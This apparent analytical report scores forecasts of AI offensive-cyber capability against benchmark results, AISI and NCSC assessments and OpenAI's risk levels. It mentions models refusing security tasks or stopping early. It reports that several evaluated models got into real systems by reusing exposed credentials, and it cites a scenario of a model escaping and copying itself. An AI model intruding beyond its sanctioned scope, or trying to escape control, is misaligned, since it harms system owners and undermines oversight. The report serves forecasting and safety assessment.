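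With two hours per task and safeguards off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15.

ExploitGym's scores depend heavily on its rule that a model must exploit the intended flaw. Mythos Preview recovered 226 flags and GPT-5.5 recovered 210, but they used a different flaw in 69 and 90 of those cases respectively, so the rule lowers their scores to 157 and 120. Sometimes the model had judged the intended flaw unexploitable and looked for another. ExploitGym mainly tests whether a model can exploit a known flaw, but these cases also show some ability to find new ones.

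The main scores also come from software with some standard protections turned off. When Wang and colleagues turned them on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45, or about 5% of the full set, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. The lower figures are more relevant to a company with updated software and normal settings.

They also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent took any action, and the remaining attempts made no progress toward an exploit. The prompts were not specially designed to get around the filters, so the result shows how the product handles direct requests, not how well it resists a skilled attacker.

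A low score doesn't always mean a model lacks the skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks while its predecessor solved 15, partly because the newer model often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

By September, OpenAI had measured GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym, about three times GPT-5.5's score in the original study. All the agents in that study combined solved 239 tasks, or 27%, including in runs of up to six hours. OpenAI's test conditions may have differed from the original study's, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

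According to MindFort, a security vendor, ExploitBench contains 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, across 13 Chrome releases, and the agent must get its own code to run. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, and Alex Goryachev reports 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model.

A perfect score can't show further improvement, so OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The score may have dropped because models learn about older flaws in training, from public reports and fixes. The newer flaws may also be harder. If prior exposure explains most of the drop, the 100% score is mainly relevant to machines that haven't been updated, and the 39% is a better guide to how a model would handle a newly public flaw.

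FrontierCyber comes closest to the problem an attacker faces when trying to break into an up-to-date product. Irregular gives the agent current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw, and a goal that testers can check. Some challenges require the agent to find a new vulnerability, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic setup. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

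The agent found several zero-days along the way. One, in a widely used open-source database, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, and a full attack would need a second flaw. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the people responsible for the products.

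Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top group, Elite. The total is therefore more informative than the difficulty labels, and Astra's 39% on Hard is not a sign that it will soon solve Elite challenges.

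Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because AISI's target, Zero Energy, was a simulated company with an accidental foothold, while Irregular's targets were real products. But a forecast that AI would defeat "a hardened target" by the end of 2026 could resolve either way unless the forecaster specified which kind of target.

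### How large the jump looks on different tests

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out about two months apart, and both took several of the same tests.

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | Completed runs that succeeded | 0% | 100% |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |
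| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | Average success rate | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular, network attack | Average success rate | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular, evasion | Average success rate | 51% | 52% |

CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage attacks, including planning and recovery from failures, so it is the test here most like a cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The average success rate slightly more than doubled, which is a large gain but much smaller than going from no successes to success on every attempt.

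Zero Energy may have contained an obstacle that GPT-5.6 Sol could not pass and GPT-6 Astra could pass reliably. A single such obstacle would turn a moderate gain in skill into a jump from 0% to 100%. The new experimental behavior that AISI observed fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Counting the steps each model completed would help show whether Sol had been close.

The short tests have the opposite problem. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on network attack, so a better model could score only slightly higher. FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench are more useful for judging the pace of change because neither model scored near the bottom or the top. But two models released two months apart are too few to show whether the gain was part of a steady trend.

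## Scoring the forecasts that gave numbers

Two early forecasts of AI hacking ability predicted scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2024. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%. The median respondent in a survey that closed in January 2025 had expected 62%, and the *Security Forecast* of AI 2027 had predicted 80% in April 2025.

The survey clearly predicted slower progress than occurred. AI 2027's forecast for 2025 looks almost perfect, but its figure refers to something slightly different from the published score. Its forecast for 2026 was probably too slow as well.

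### What a Cybench score measures

The puzzles cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. At least one human team solved each puzzle in the original competitions, so a score of 100% is possible. Their difficulty, measured by the fastest team's solving time, is spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the score should rise gradually as agents solve harder puzzles.

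Zhang and colleagues also split each puzzle into smaller questions that guide the agent toward the answer. The scores here come from the harder version, without these questions. Most are averages over first attempts, called "pass@1". A "pass@10" score counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so it can only be equal or higher.

The Cybench puzzles and their solutions are public. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that models were less likely to have seen the answers in training, but this helps less with each new generation of models. Some of the later gains may come from memorized solutions, which makes Cybench a worse measure of ability. We can still score the forecasts the same way, because forecasters were predicting the Cybench score, whatever caused it.

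### The AI 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most of the 421 respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

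In five of the questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the answers with the survey's organizers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
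| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low for OSWorld. The largest miss was on Cybench, at 20 points, or about eight of the 40 puzzles.

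### The size of the miss

Twenty points can mean different amounts of progress in different parts of the scale. A model that goes from 50% to 70% has learned to solve two-fifths of the puzzles it used to fail. One that goes from 75% to 95% has learned to solve four-fifths of them. Log-odds allow for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. For Cybench, the log-odds are −0.62 for the starting score of 35%, 0.49 for the forecast of 62% and 1.52 for the result of 82%. Respondents expected a rise of 1.11, and the actual rise was 2.14, about 1.9 times as large. The same ratio is 1.4 for OSWorld, 1.0 for FrontierMath and 0.7 for SWE-bench Verified. Log-odds don't apply to RE-Bench because its scores can go above 1, but its raw score rose by 0.53, against a forecast rise of 0.50.

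Part of the Cybench error came from the question, which gave the best score as 35% because the organizers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same move in log-odds, their median would have been about 71%. On that assumption, the old starting score explains about 40% of the error. The rest is a real underestimate, since even from 45% the score moved about 1.5 times as far as they expected.

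Epoch AI suggests two more reasons, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their answers. Some said the benchmark looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny.

Someone who gave a low number for the second reason, because they expected secrecy, was wrong about what companies would publish but may have been right about ability. The outcome depended heavily on one company's decision to publish. The 82% matches the score in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report on safety tests released with the model in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, scored 60%. If Anthropic had left Cybench out of the Opus 4.5 report, and no other developer had published a higher score, the survey's 62% would have looked excellent.

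The rise also came late in the year. TakeOverBench, a website that collects benchmark results relevant to AI takeover, lists 38% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August and 55% for Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Anyone who checked the forecast in August could reasonably have concluded that the respondents had overestimated progress.

Some forecasters did better than the median. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three members of the group behind AI 2027 did particularly well on the Cybench question. They finished 10th, 16th and 41st overall out of 413. Only staff who agreed to be named are included, so these results may make the group look better than it was. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* shows an even closer estimate of 82.6%, from nine forecasters. But the page doesn't date that estimate, and one made in December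 would deserve little credit.

### AI 2027's hacking figures

Romeo Dean, who also worked on the survey, wrote AI 2027's security forecast. It gives figures for the best model inside "OpenBrain", the fictional leading US AI company. Besides Cybench scores, Dean predicted a "hacking horizon", the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by the time a top team of five professionals would need. The AI must also be as cheap or as fast as the team.

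The last column below uses the doubling-time formula from the section on task length.

| Date | Cybench | Hacking horizon | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 1.0 month |

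Dean worked out these figures in three steps.

1. He fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to past Cybench scores and continued it to 100%.
2. He converted the scores into horizons. Hacking competitions choose puzzles that people can solve and state the goal clearly, so he assumed that solving nearly all puzzles of a given length was like solving half of ordinary hacking tasks. He also assumed that on an ordinary task a team would have to try about five approaches before one worked, so he divided by five. An AI that solves every Cybench puzzle, including the 25-hour one, therefore gets a hacking horizon of 5 hours.
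3. Cybench can't measure anything beyond 100%, so from 2027 he tied the horizon to the scenario's assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup goes from 2 times at the end of 2026 to 5 times in April 2027 and 25 times in August.

The doubling times of under two months therefore come from an assumption about automated research, and no hacking data directly supports them. They also can't be scored until next year.

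The first two doubling times can be compared with measurements, and AISI's estimate of 4.7 months since late 2024 falls between them. Comparing doubling times is fairer than comparing the horizons themselves, because being off by a constant factor when converting Cybench scores to hours wouldn't affect a doubling time. Dean's figures imply fivefold growth during 2025, while AISI's rate implies 5.9-fold growth a year. That is close for a forecast made in April 2025, especially since AISI's own estimate of the doubling time was still 8 months in November.

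### When Cybench stopped being useful

Dean expected a perfect score by December 2026. Public results got there, or very close, between February and April.

| Model | Announced | Reported Cybench score | Puzzles used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 37 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 35 |

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The 93% was for first attempts, and within 30 attempts the model solved every puzzle. Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported success on all ten attempts at every puzzle. The forecast was eight to ten months too slow, depending on which date is used.

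Anthropic never reported a result on all 40 puzzles, and the number it used shrank because it left some out for technical problems or lack of time. If Mythos Preview had failed all five missing puzzles, its full score would have been 87.5%. That is unlikely, since it never failed on the other 35, but a strict scorer could still refuse to count its result as 100%.

Anthropic has also changed its figures for older models. In February it gave Opus 4.5 a score of 79% on the smaller set of 37. In April it found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, and its corrected chart shows Opus 4.5 at 89% and Opus 4.6 at 100%. With either figure for Opus 4.5, the score moved further than the survey's respondents expected, 1.8 times as far if 79% is right and 2.4 times as far if 89% is.

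### Why AI 2027 is hard to score exactly

Nobody has published results under the exact rules Dean used. Some of the differences in the rules make the published figures too low for a fair comparison, and others make them too high.

| AI 2027's terms | What published results use | Effect on the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Best model inside a company | Models the company has announced | Too low |
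| Ten attempts, with feedback on each | Usually first attempts | Too low |
| Costs no more than a human would | No limit tied to human wages | Too high |
| Hours for a top five-person team | Hours for one expert | Too high |
| 50% success | 80% success, for AISI's horizons | Too low |

Only the first three rows matter for the Cybench figures. An unreleased model with ten attempts per puzzle would probably have beaten 82% in December 2025. Anthropic announced Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a version of it may already have existed by then. The cost rule could lower the score, particularly on puzzles that people solve in a few minutes, since a few minutes of wages don't buy much computing. Overall, I think the forecast was more likely somewhat low than nearly exact, even though 80% is close to 82%.

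The horizon figures are harder to score because the result depends on how team time converts to one expert's time. Dean multiplied team hours by five to get working hours. On that basis, his 50 minutes for December 2025 equals about 4.2 hours of expert work, and his curve reaches about 5 hours by early February 2026.

The Lyptus Research study is the closest comparison because it also used a 50% success rate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the best models of early 2026 had a horizon of 3.2 expert hours, which would make AI 2027's forecast slightly too high. But that result came with the smaller token budget. With the larger one, GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours, about twice Dean's figure. Multiplying by five also assumes that a team can divide the work perfectly. If a task can't be divided, five people take as long as one, and even 3.2 hours is well above the one-hour forecast.

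AISI's figures, by contrast, are below Dean's curve. AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes at 80% success, which corresponds to between 32 and 64 minutes at 50% under the two example slopes used earlier. Dean's curve is at 2.8 expert hours for the end of September 2025. AISI's low token cap could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

By May 2026, the evidence had shifted toward faster progress than Dean forecast. A newer version of Mythos Preview was completing The Last Ones, a range that takes a person 20 hours, in more than half its attempts. Dean's curve doesn't reach 20 expert hours until November. This suggests that progress was ahead of the forecast, but results from one range can't show by how much.

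### How others have graded AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), which grades the group's own scenario, estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. It gives no number for hacking, saying only briefly that AI seemed very good at helping human hackers but that its ability to work alone was unclear.

Progress on Cybench was faster than predicted. Dean expected the score to take 24 months from December 2024 to reach 100%, but public models took 14 to 16 months, which is 1.5 to 1.7 times the predicted speed. Applying the overall pace of 65% to hacking would have put saturation around the end of 2027.

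FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped with AI 2027's timelines and was the most conservative of the groups involved. Its *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, compares Mythos Preview with the scenario, in which training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic likewise attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Partly because of such parallels, FutureSearch moved its median date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

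This is weaker evidence than a Cybench score. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many details of the story were right, and anyone looking for parallels after the event will tend to find them. The timing also depends on which passage Mythos Preview is compared with. The line about the good hacker describes late 2025, so Mythos Preview would be a few months late. FutureSearch also compares Mythos Preview with a passage set in January 2027, about a model that might be able to escape and copy itself, but says it hasn't reached that level.

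*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, gives a firmer assessment. It reported in April 2026 that most capability predictions were behind schedule, but that AI had started finding zero-days on its own about a year early. That assessment matches Mythos Preview to the scenario's January 2027 model, but January 2027 is nine months after April 2026, and finding zero-days is only part of what the scenario describes for that model.

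### Earlier predictions and expert panels

Some people predicted strong AI hacking well before these forecasts. In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the leading language model of 2030 to be superhuman at coding, hacking and math. He called these predictions his "median bet" and said they might be wrong.

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 can't be scored yet, because the date is more than three years away and "superhuman hacking" still needs a definition. AI agents already do many security tasks much faster than people, but GPT-6 Astra failed every challenge in the hardest group of Irregular's FrontierCyber. Steinhardt's essay got the direction right when agents could do very little hacking, and nothing so far suggests that 2030 was too early.

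Expert panels have tended to ask about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, held in May and June 2026. One question was about the losses that cybercrime victims would report to the FBI, depending on how fast AI progressed through 2030. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

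| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Even the rapid column implies that losses will grow only about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, compared with about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The experts therefore expected higher losses under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, but did not expect losses to grow faster than they recently had.

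We can't tell from these forecasts whether experts foresaw AI hacking ability. Reported losses include a great deal of fraud, and many respondents expected deepfakes and personalized messages to drive the increase. The 2026 figures also aren't available yet. When they are, it will still be unclear which column to compare them with, since the two scenarios depend on progress up to 2030.

### Who was too slow, and who was close

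| Forecast | Made | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey, Cybench at the end of 2025 | By January 2025 | Too slow |
| AI 2027, Cybench at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | Close, probably a little slow |
| AI 2027, Cybench at 100% | April 2025 | Too slow by 8 to 10 months |
| AI 2027, growth of the hacking horizon in 2025 | April 2025 | Close |
| Steinhardt, superhuman hacking by 2030 | 2023 | Open |
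| Forecasting Research Institute, cybercrime losses | June 2026 | Open |

The survey and AI 2027 are not independent tests of forecasters in general, because Dean worked on both, both use the same 40 puzzles, and Anthropic's models produced all the deciding scores. AI 2027 also came out more than two months after the survey closed, so Dean had more information than the respondents. AI 2027's better result is some evidence of skill, but it is based on very few questions.

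None of the forecasts that can be scored clearly overestimated how fast AI hacking ability would grow, but the survey respondents and AI 2027 both overestimated progress in software engineering. Survey respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. AI 2027 predicted 85% by the middle of that year, when the best score was 74.5%. It would have been a mistake to assume from these misses that hacking ability would also grow more slowly than forecast.

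## Scoring official warnings and company risk thresholds

The AI 2025 survey and AI 2027 contain numerical forecasts. Government agencies usually express likelihood in words, such as the NCSC's "unlikely" and "highly likely". AI companies publish risk levels, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", and other people forecast when a model will reach them.

### Turning "unlikely" into a number

NCSC analysts use the probability yardstick, a set of seven terms that each cover a range of probabilities. They avoid exact figures such as 55%, which would make their judgements look more precise than they are. The ranges below come from the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The last two columns give the Brier score at each end of the range.

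| Term | Probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | 0.90–1.00 | Under 0.01 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.01–0.04 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 0.42–0.56 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 0.25–0.36 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% | 0.06–0.20 | 0.30–0.56 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 0.01–0.04 | 0.64–0.81 |
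| Almost certain | 95% or more | Under 0.01 | 0.90–1.00 |

The middle of the range for "unlikely" is 30%, which scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If an agency were perfectly calibrated, 30% of the events it called unlikely would happen, and its "unlikely" forecasts would score 0.21 on average, only a little better than the 0.25 baseline.

British analysts can also separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how good their evidence is and how quickly the subject is changing. The Brier score doesn't include this rating, so an "unlikely" based on decades of data is scored the same way as an "unlikely" about a technology that is two years old.

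### The January 2024 assessment

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that "more advanced uses" of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. It didn't define "advanced", but gave advanced malware generation as an example of what the most capable states might do.

The first publicly known case of AI running most of a state-sponsored hacking campaign came in November 2025, well after the deadline. The forecast therefore probably resolves in the NCSC's favor, with a score of 0.06 to 0.12.

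This forecast was fairly easy because it had less than a year to run, and even in August 2024 the best Cybench agents could only solve puzzles that took people up to 11 minutes. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility that some states had enough malware to train an AI model to write code that security filters would miss. If a state secretly did that in 2024, the forecast was wrong, but outsiders can't tell whether any did. The NCSC also assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, so it could have set the forecast aside if one had occurred.

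The same assessment includes a table predicting how much AI would help different kinds of attackers over the following two years, which is a harder test of its accuracy. For the most capable states, the NCSC expected "minimal uplift" in lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network). It saw only a realistic possibility of uplift in tools such as malware and exploits, and expected this work to keep relying on human expertise.

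The November 2025 campaign fell within the two-year period, and AI did much of the exploitation. If that counts as uplift in tools, the NCSC's "realistic possibility" scores 0.25 to 0.36, and the NCSC somewhat underestimated the uplift. But one campaign can't show how much AI was helping capable states in general, and nobody can measure "minimal uplift" without a definition.

The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would be a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. That sign would make a poor resolution rule, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, and better defenses could hide the effect of AI.

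### Three readings of the May 2025 forecast

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks was unlikely "to 2027", and that skilled people would need to stay in the loop. Even the deadline is ambiguous, since "to 2027" could mean the start of that year, which is less than four weeks away, or the end, which is more than a year away.

The word "development" is more ambiguous. It could mean that someone has built a system capable of such an attack, that a test has demonstrated the capability, or that an attacker has used it. These events could happen years apart.

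AISI's Zero Energy result is the best evidence that a test has shown a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack. Both Astra models got through a hardened network with no human guidance, so "fully automated" fits well. "End-to-end" fits less well, because the models started with a foothold inside the network and skipped the first stage of an attack. Whether the attack was "advanced" depends on how much the lack of active defenders matters. A lenient scorer would accept the result, while a strict one would wait for AISI to repeat the test without the foothold.

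The same result provides most of the public evidence that anyone has built such a system, since the models needed only a scaffold and a goal. A government or criminal group could have built one in secret, but a scorer couldn't use it as evidence. Scoring the interpretation about attackers requires evidence from real attacks.

### What real attackers have done

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) summarizes a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to do about 80–90% of the work, including reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. The campaign came close to the NCSC's description but did not meet it, because people still did some of the work. The percentage doesn't measure how important their part was. If people chose the targets and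 approved each stage, they could have made most of the decisions while doing a tenth of the work.

Six months later, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, still referred to the use of AI tools "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", as quoted in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. No attacker was directing them, so these cases were more automated than the espionage campaign. But most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials, so the intrusions are hard to call advanced.

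Meanwhile, AI was helping software makers find and fix flaws at record rates, but a comparable rise in attacks had not appeared by late September. Officials still hadn't seen one on 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), even though the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that day of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Nobody can score that warning, because "real prospect" isn't one of the seven terms and "coming months" has no end date.

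Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be true, because officials had earlier compared the number of attacks with the surge in newly found flaws, while the later statement covered only attacks that used AI. If existing attackers switched to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total barely changed. Martin gives no figures for the rise, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was new activity.

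The NCSC's annual statistics can't settle this either, because they cover a year that ended just before the rise began. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) lists 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. Most of the successful attacks that year used familiar methods, and at large organizations 88% of incidents began in one of four common ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

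The attacks behind the autumn rise affected several sectors. One of the AI tools involved was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC found the activity "noisy", meaning that defenders could detect it easily, though Martin notes that the agency warned future tools might be stealthier. Easily detected attacks on known kinds of weakness don't fit the term "advanced" well, regardless of how much of the attack AI carries out.

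### Has the May 2025 forecast resolved?

| Reading | Status in early December 2026 | Score at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A test has shown such an attack | Arguably yes | 0.49 |
| Someone has built a system that can do it | Arguably yes | 0.49 |
| An attacker has used one | No known case | 0.09, if none appears |

The most natural reading is that the forecast is about attackers. The NCSC made it in an assessment of threats to the UK, and wrote in the next sentence that "skilled cyber actors" will need to stay in the loop. On that reading, the forecast is unresolved but looks correct so far. The best argument for the other readings is that the NCSC wrote "development" when it could have written "use".

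Anyone using the forecast to decide how soon to prepare would also care about the earlier stages, since a capability shown in a test can reach attackers later. The NCSC seems to agree that the test result mattered. On 1 December it published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency told organizations to reassess their cyber risk because of it.

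The score changes by 0.40 depending on how the warning is read, but by at most 0.14 depending on which number in the "unlikely" range is used. The description of the event therefore mattered nearly three times as much as the vagueness of the word "unlikely". Giving a figure of 30% would have helped little. A sentence defining what counted as an attack and who had to carry it out would have settled most of the disagreement.

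The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely". This makes more sense as a statement of low confidence than as a separate forecast. Read that way, it doesn't change the probability of 30%, but the NCSC was telling readers that it might soon have to revise that figure. The agency did replace the assessment in November 2026, with one that runs to 2028. If we treat the statement as a forecast of 65% and count the events of 2026 as a surprise, it scores 0.12. But almost any large change could count as a surprise, so the forecast was hard to get wrong.

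Some of the other forecasts in the May 2025 assessment clearly did well. The NCSC called it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards of available models and on commercial tools for authorized security testing, to sell AI-enabled hacking as a service. In November 2026 it reported attackers using repurposed testing software with open models or access from illegal resellers. If that is close enough to count, the forecast scores 0.01 to 0.04. The agency also expected AI to increase attacks mainly by improving existing methods, which matches the attacks it saw that autumn.

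The NCSC was therefore better at predicting how attackers would use AI than how capable the models would become. This is not very surprising, because it has classified intelligence on attackers but no obvious advantage in predicting AI research.

### A question with a strict rule

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since ended, used a much more careful rule when it asked whether a state or state-linked group would use AI in an attack that seriously disrupted essential infrastructure in a G20 country by the end of June 2026. The question opened on 19 December 2025, drew 327 forecasts from 67 people, and resolved No. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, which scores 0.0016.

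RAND Forecasting Initiative required three things for a Yes:

1. The attackers used AI in a substantial way. Credible reporting that described the attack as "AI-enabled" or similar was enough.
2. A government, a major security company or another listed type of source attributed the attack to a state or a state-linked group.
3. The attack measurably disrupted infrastructure, for example through an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million.

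The score is less impressive than it looks because the 4% was the last forecast before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack to happen. A fairer test would average the crowd's score over every day the question was open, since forecasts made in January had to cover six months.

The No is also weak evidence about AI hacking ability. The rule set a low bar for AI involvement, so even AI-written phishing messages could count, but its other conditions were strict. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed would have failed the third condition even if it had fallen within the dates, because spying alone did not count as disruption. Attacks by criminals did not count either. All the conditions had to be met before the deadline, and attribution often takes months, so an attack in June could easily have come too late.

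An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 shows how narrow the question was. The UK and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service, and Constantin reports that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. Whether or not the attackers used AI, it would not have counted, because it failed and because Poland wasn't on the list of G20 countries.

Two people who disagree about AI would almost certainly agree on how to resolve RAND's question, but they would learn little from the answer about what they disagree on. The NCSC's forecast is about exactly the ability they care about, but they could argue indefinitely about whether it came true.

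### OpenAI's risk levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. The original 2023 version had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A level has no date, so it becomes a forecast only when someone predicts when a model will reach it.

In the AI 2025 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's cybersecurity rating would rise from Low to Medium by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The rating rose, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored, though the median respondent was far from sure.

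The question's exact wording, in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, required OpenAI to report a score of Medium or higher before safeguards ("pre-mitigation"). An earlier review of the survey, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, lists the starting level as Medium. This is probably a mistake, because the question would then have been settled before anyone made a forecast.

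The higher levels followed quickly.

| Date | OpenAI's position on cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | A model has reached Medium |
| February 2026 | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI believes Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

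OpenAI's models scored 27% on internal CTF tasks in August 2025 and 76% in November, and the company warned that upcoming models might reach High. Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models* summarizes High as the point where a model could enable working zero-day exploits or assist stealthy intrusions into companies. The warning was right, but it can't be scored as a forecast because "might" doesn't state a probability.

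A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

The Critical rating alone doesn't prove that the NCSC was wrong. The second condition is close to what the NCSC called unlikely, but either condition is enough for the rating, and the evidence that OpenAI published in September mostly concerns the first. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits. It also found and used two zero-days during a benchmark run. The plain-language meaning of Critical in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise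 covers finding and exploiting flaws but doesn't mention whole attacks. The rating therefore doesn't show that Astra could carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's test three months later is better evidence for that.

### When a company judges its own threshold

OpenAI defines its risk thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and decides when a model has crossed a threshold. Its ratings are therefore a weak way to settle a forecast, even if everyone at the company is honest.

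The definitions leave so much to judgement that a forecaster who knew exactly what GPT-6 Astra could do might still have predicted the wrong rating. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be. Its published examples from the expert-led tests are one browser and one operating system. Irregular, which also tested Astra, concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

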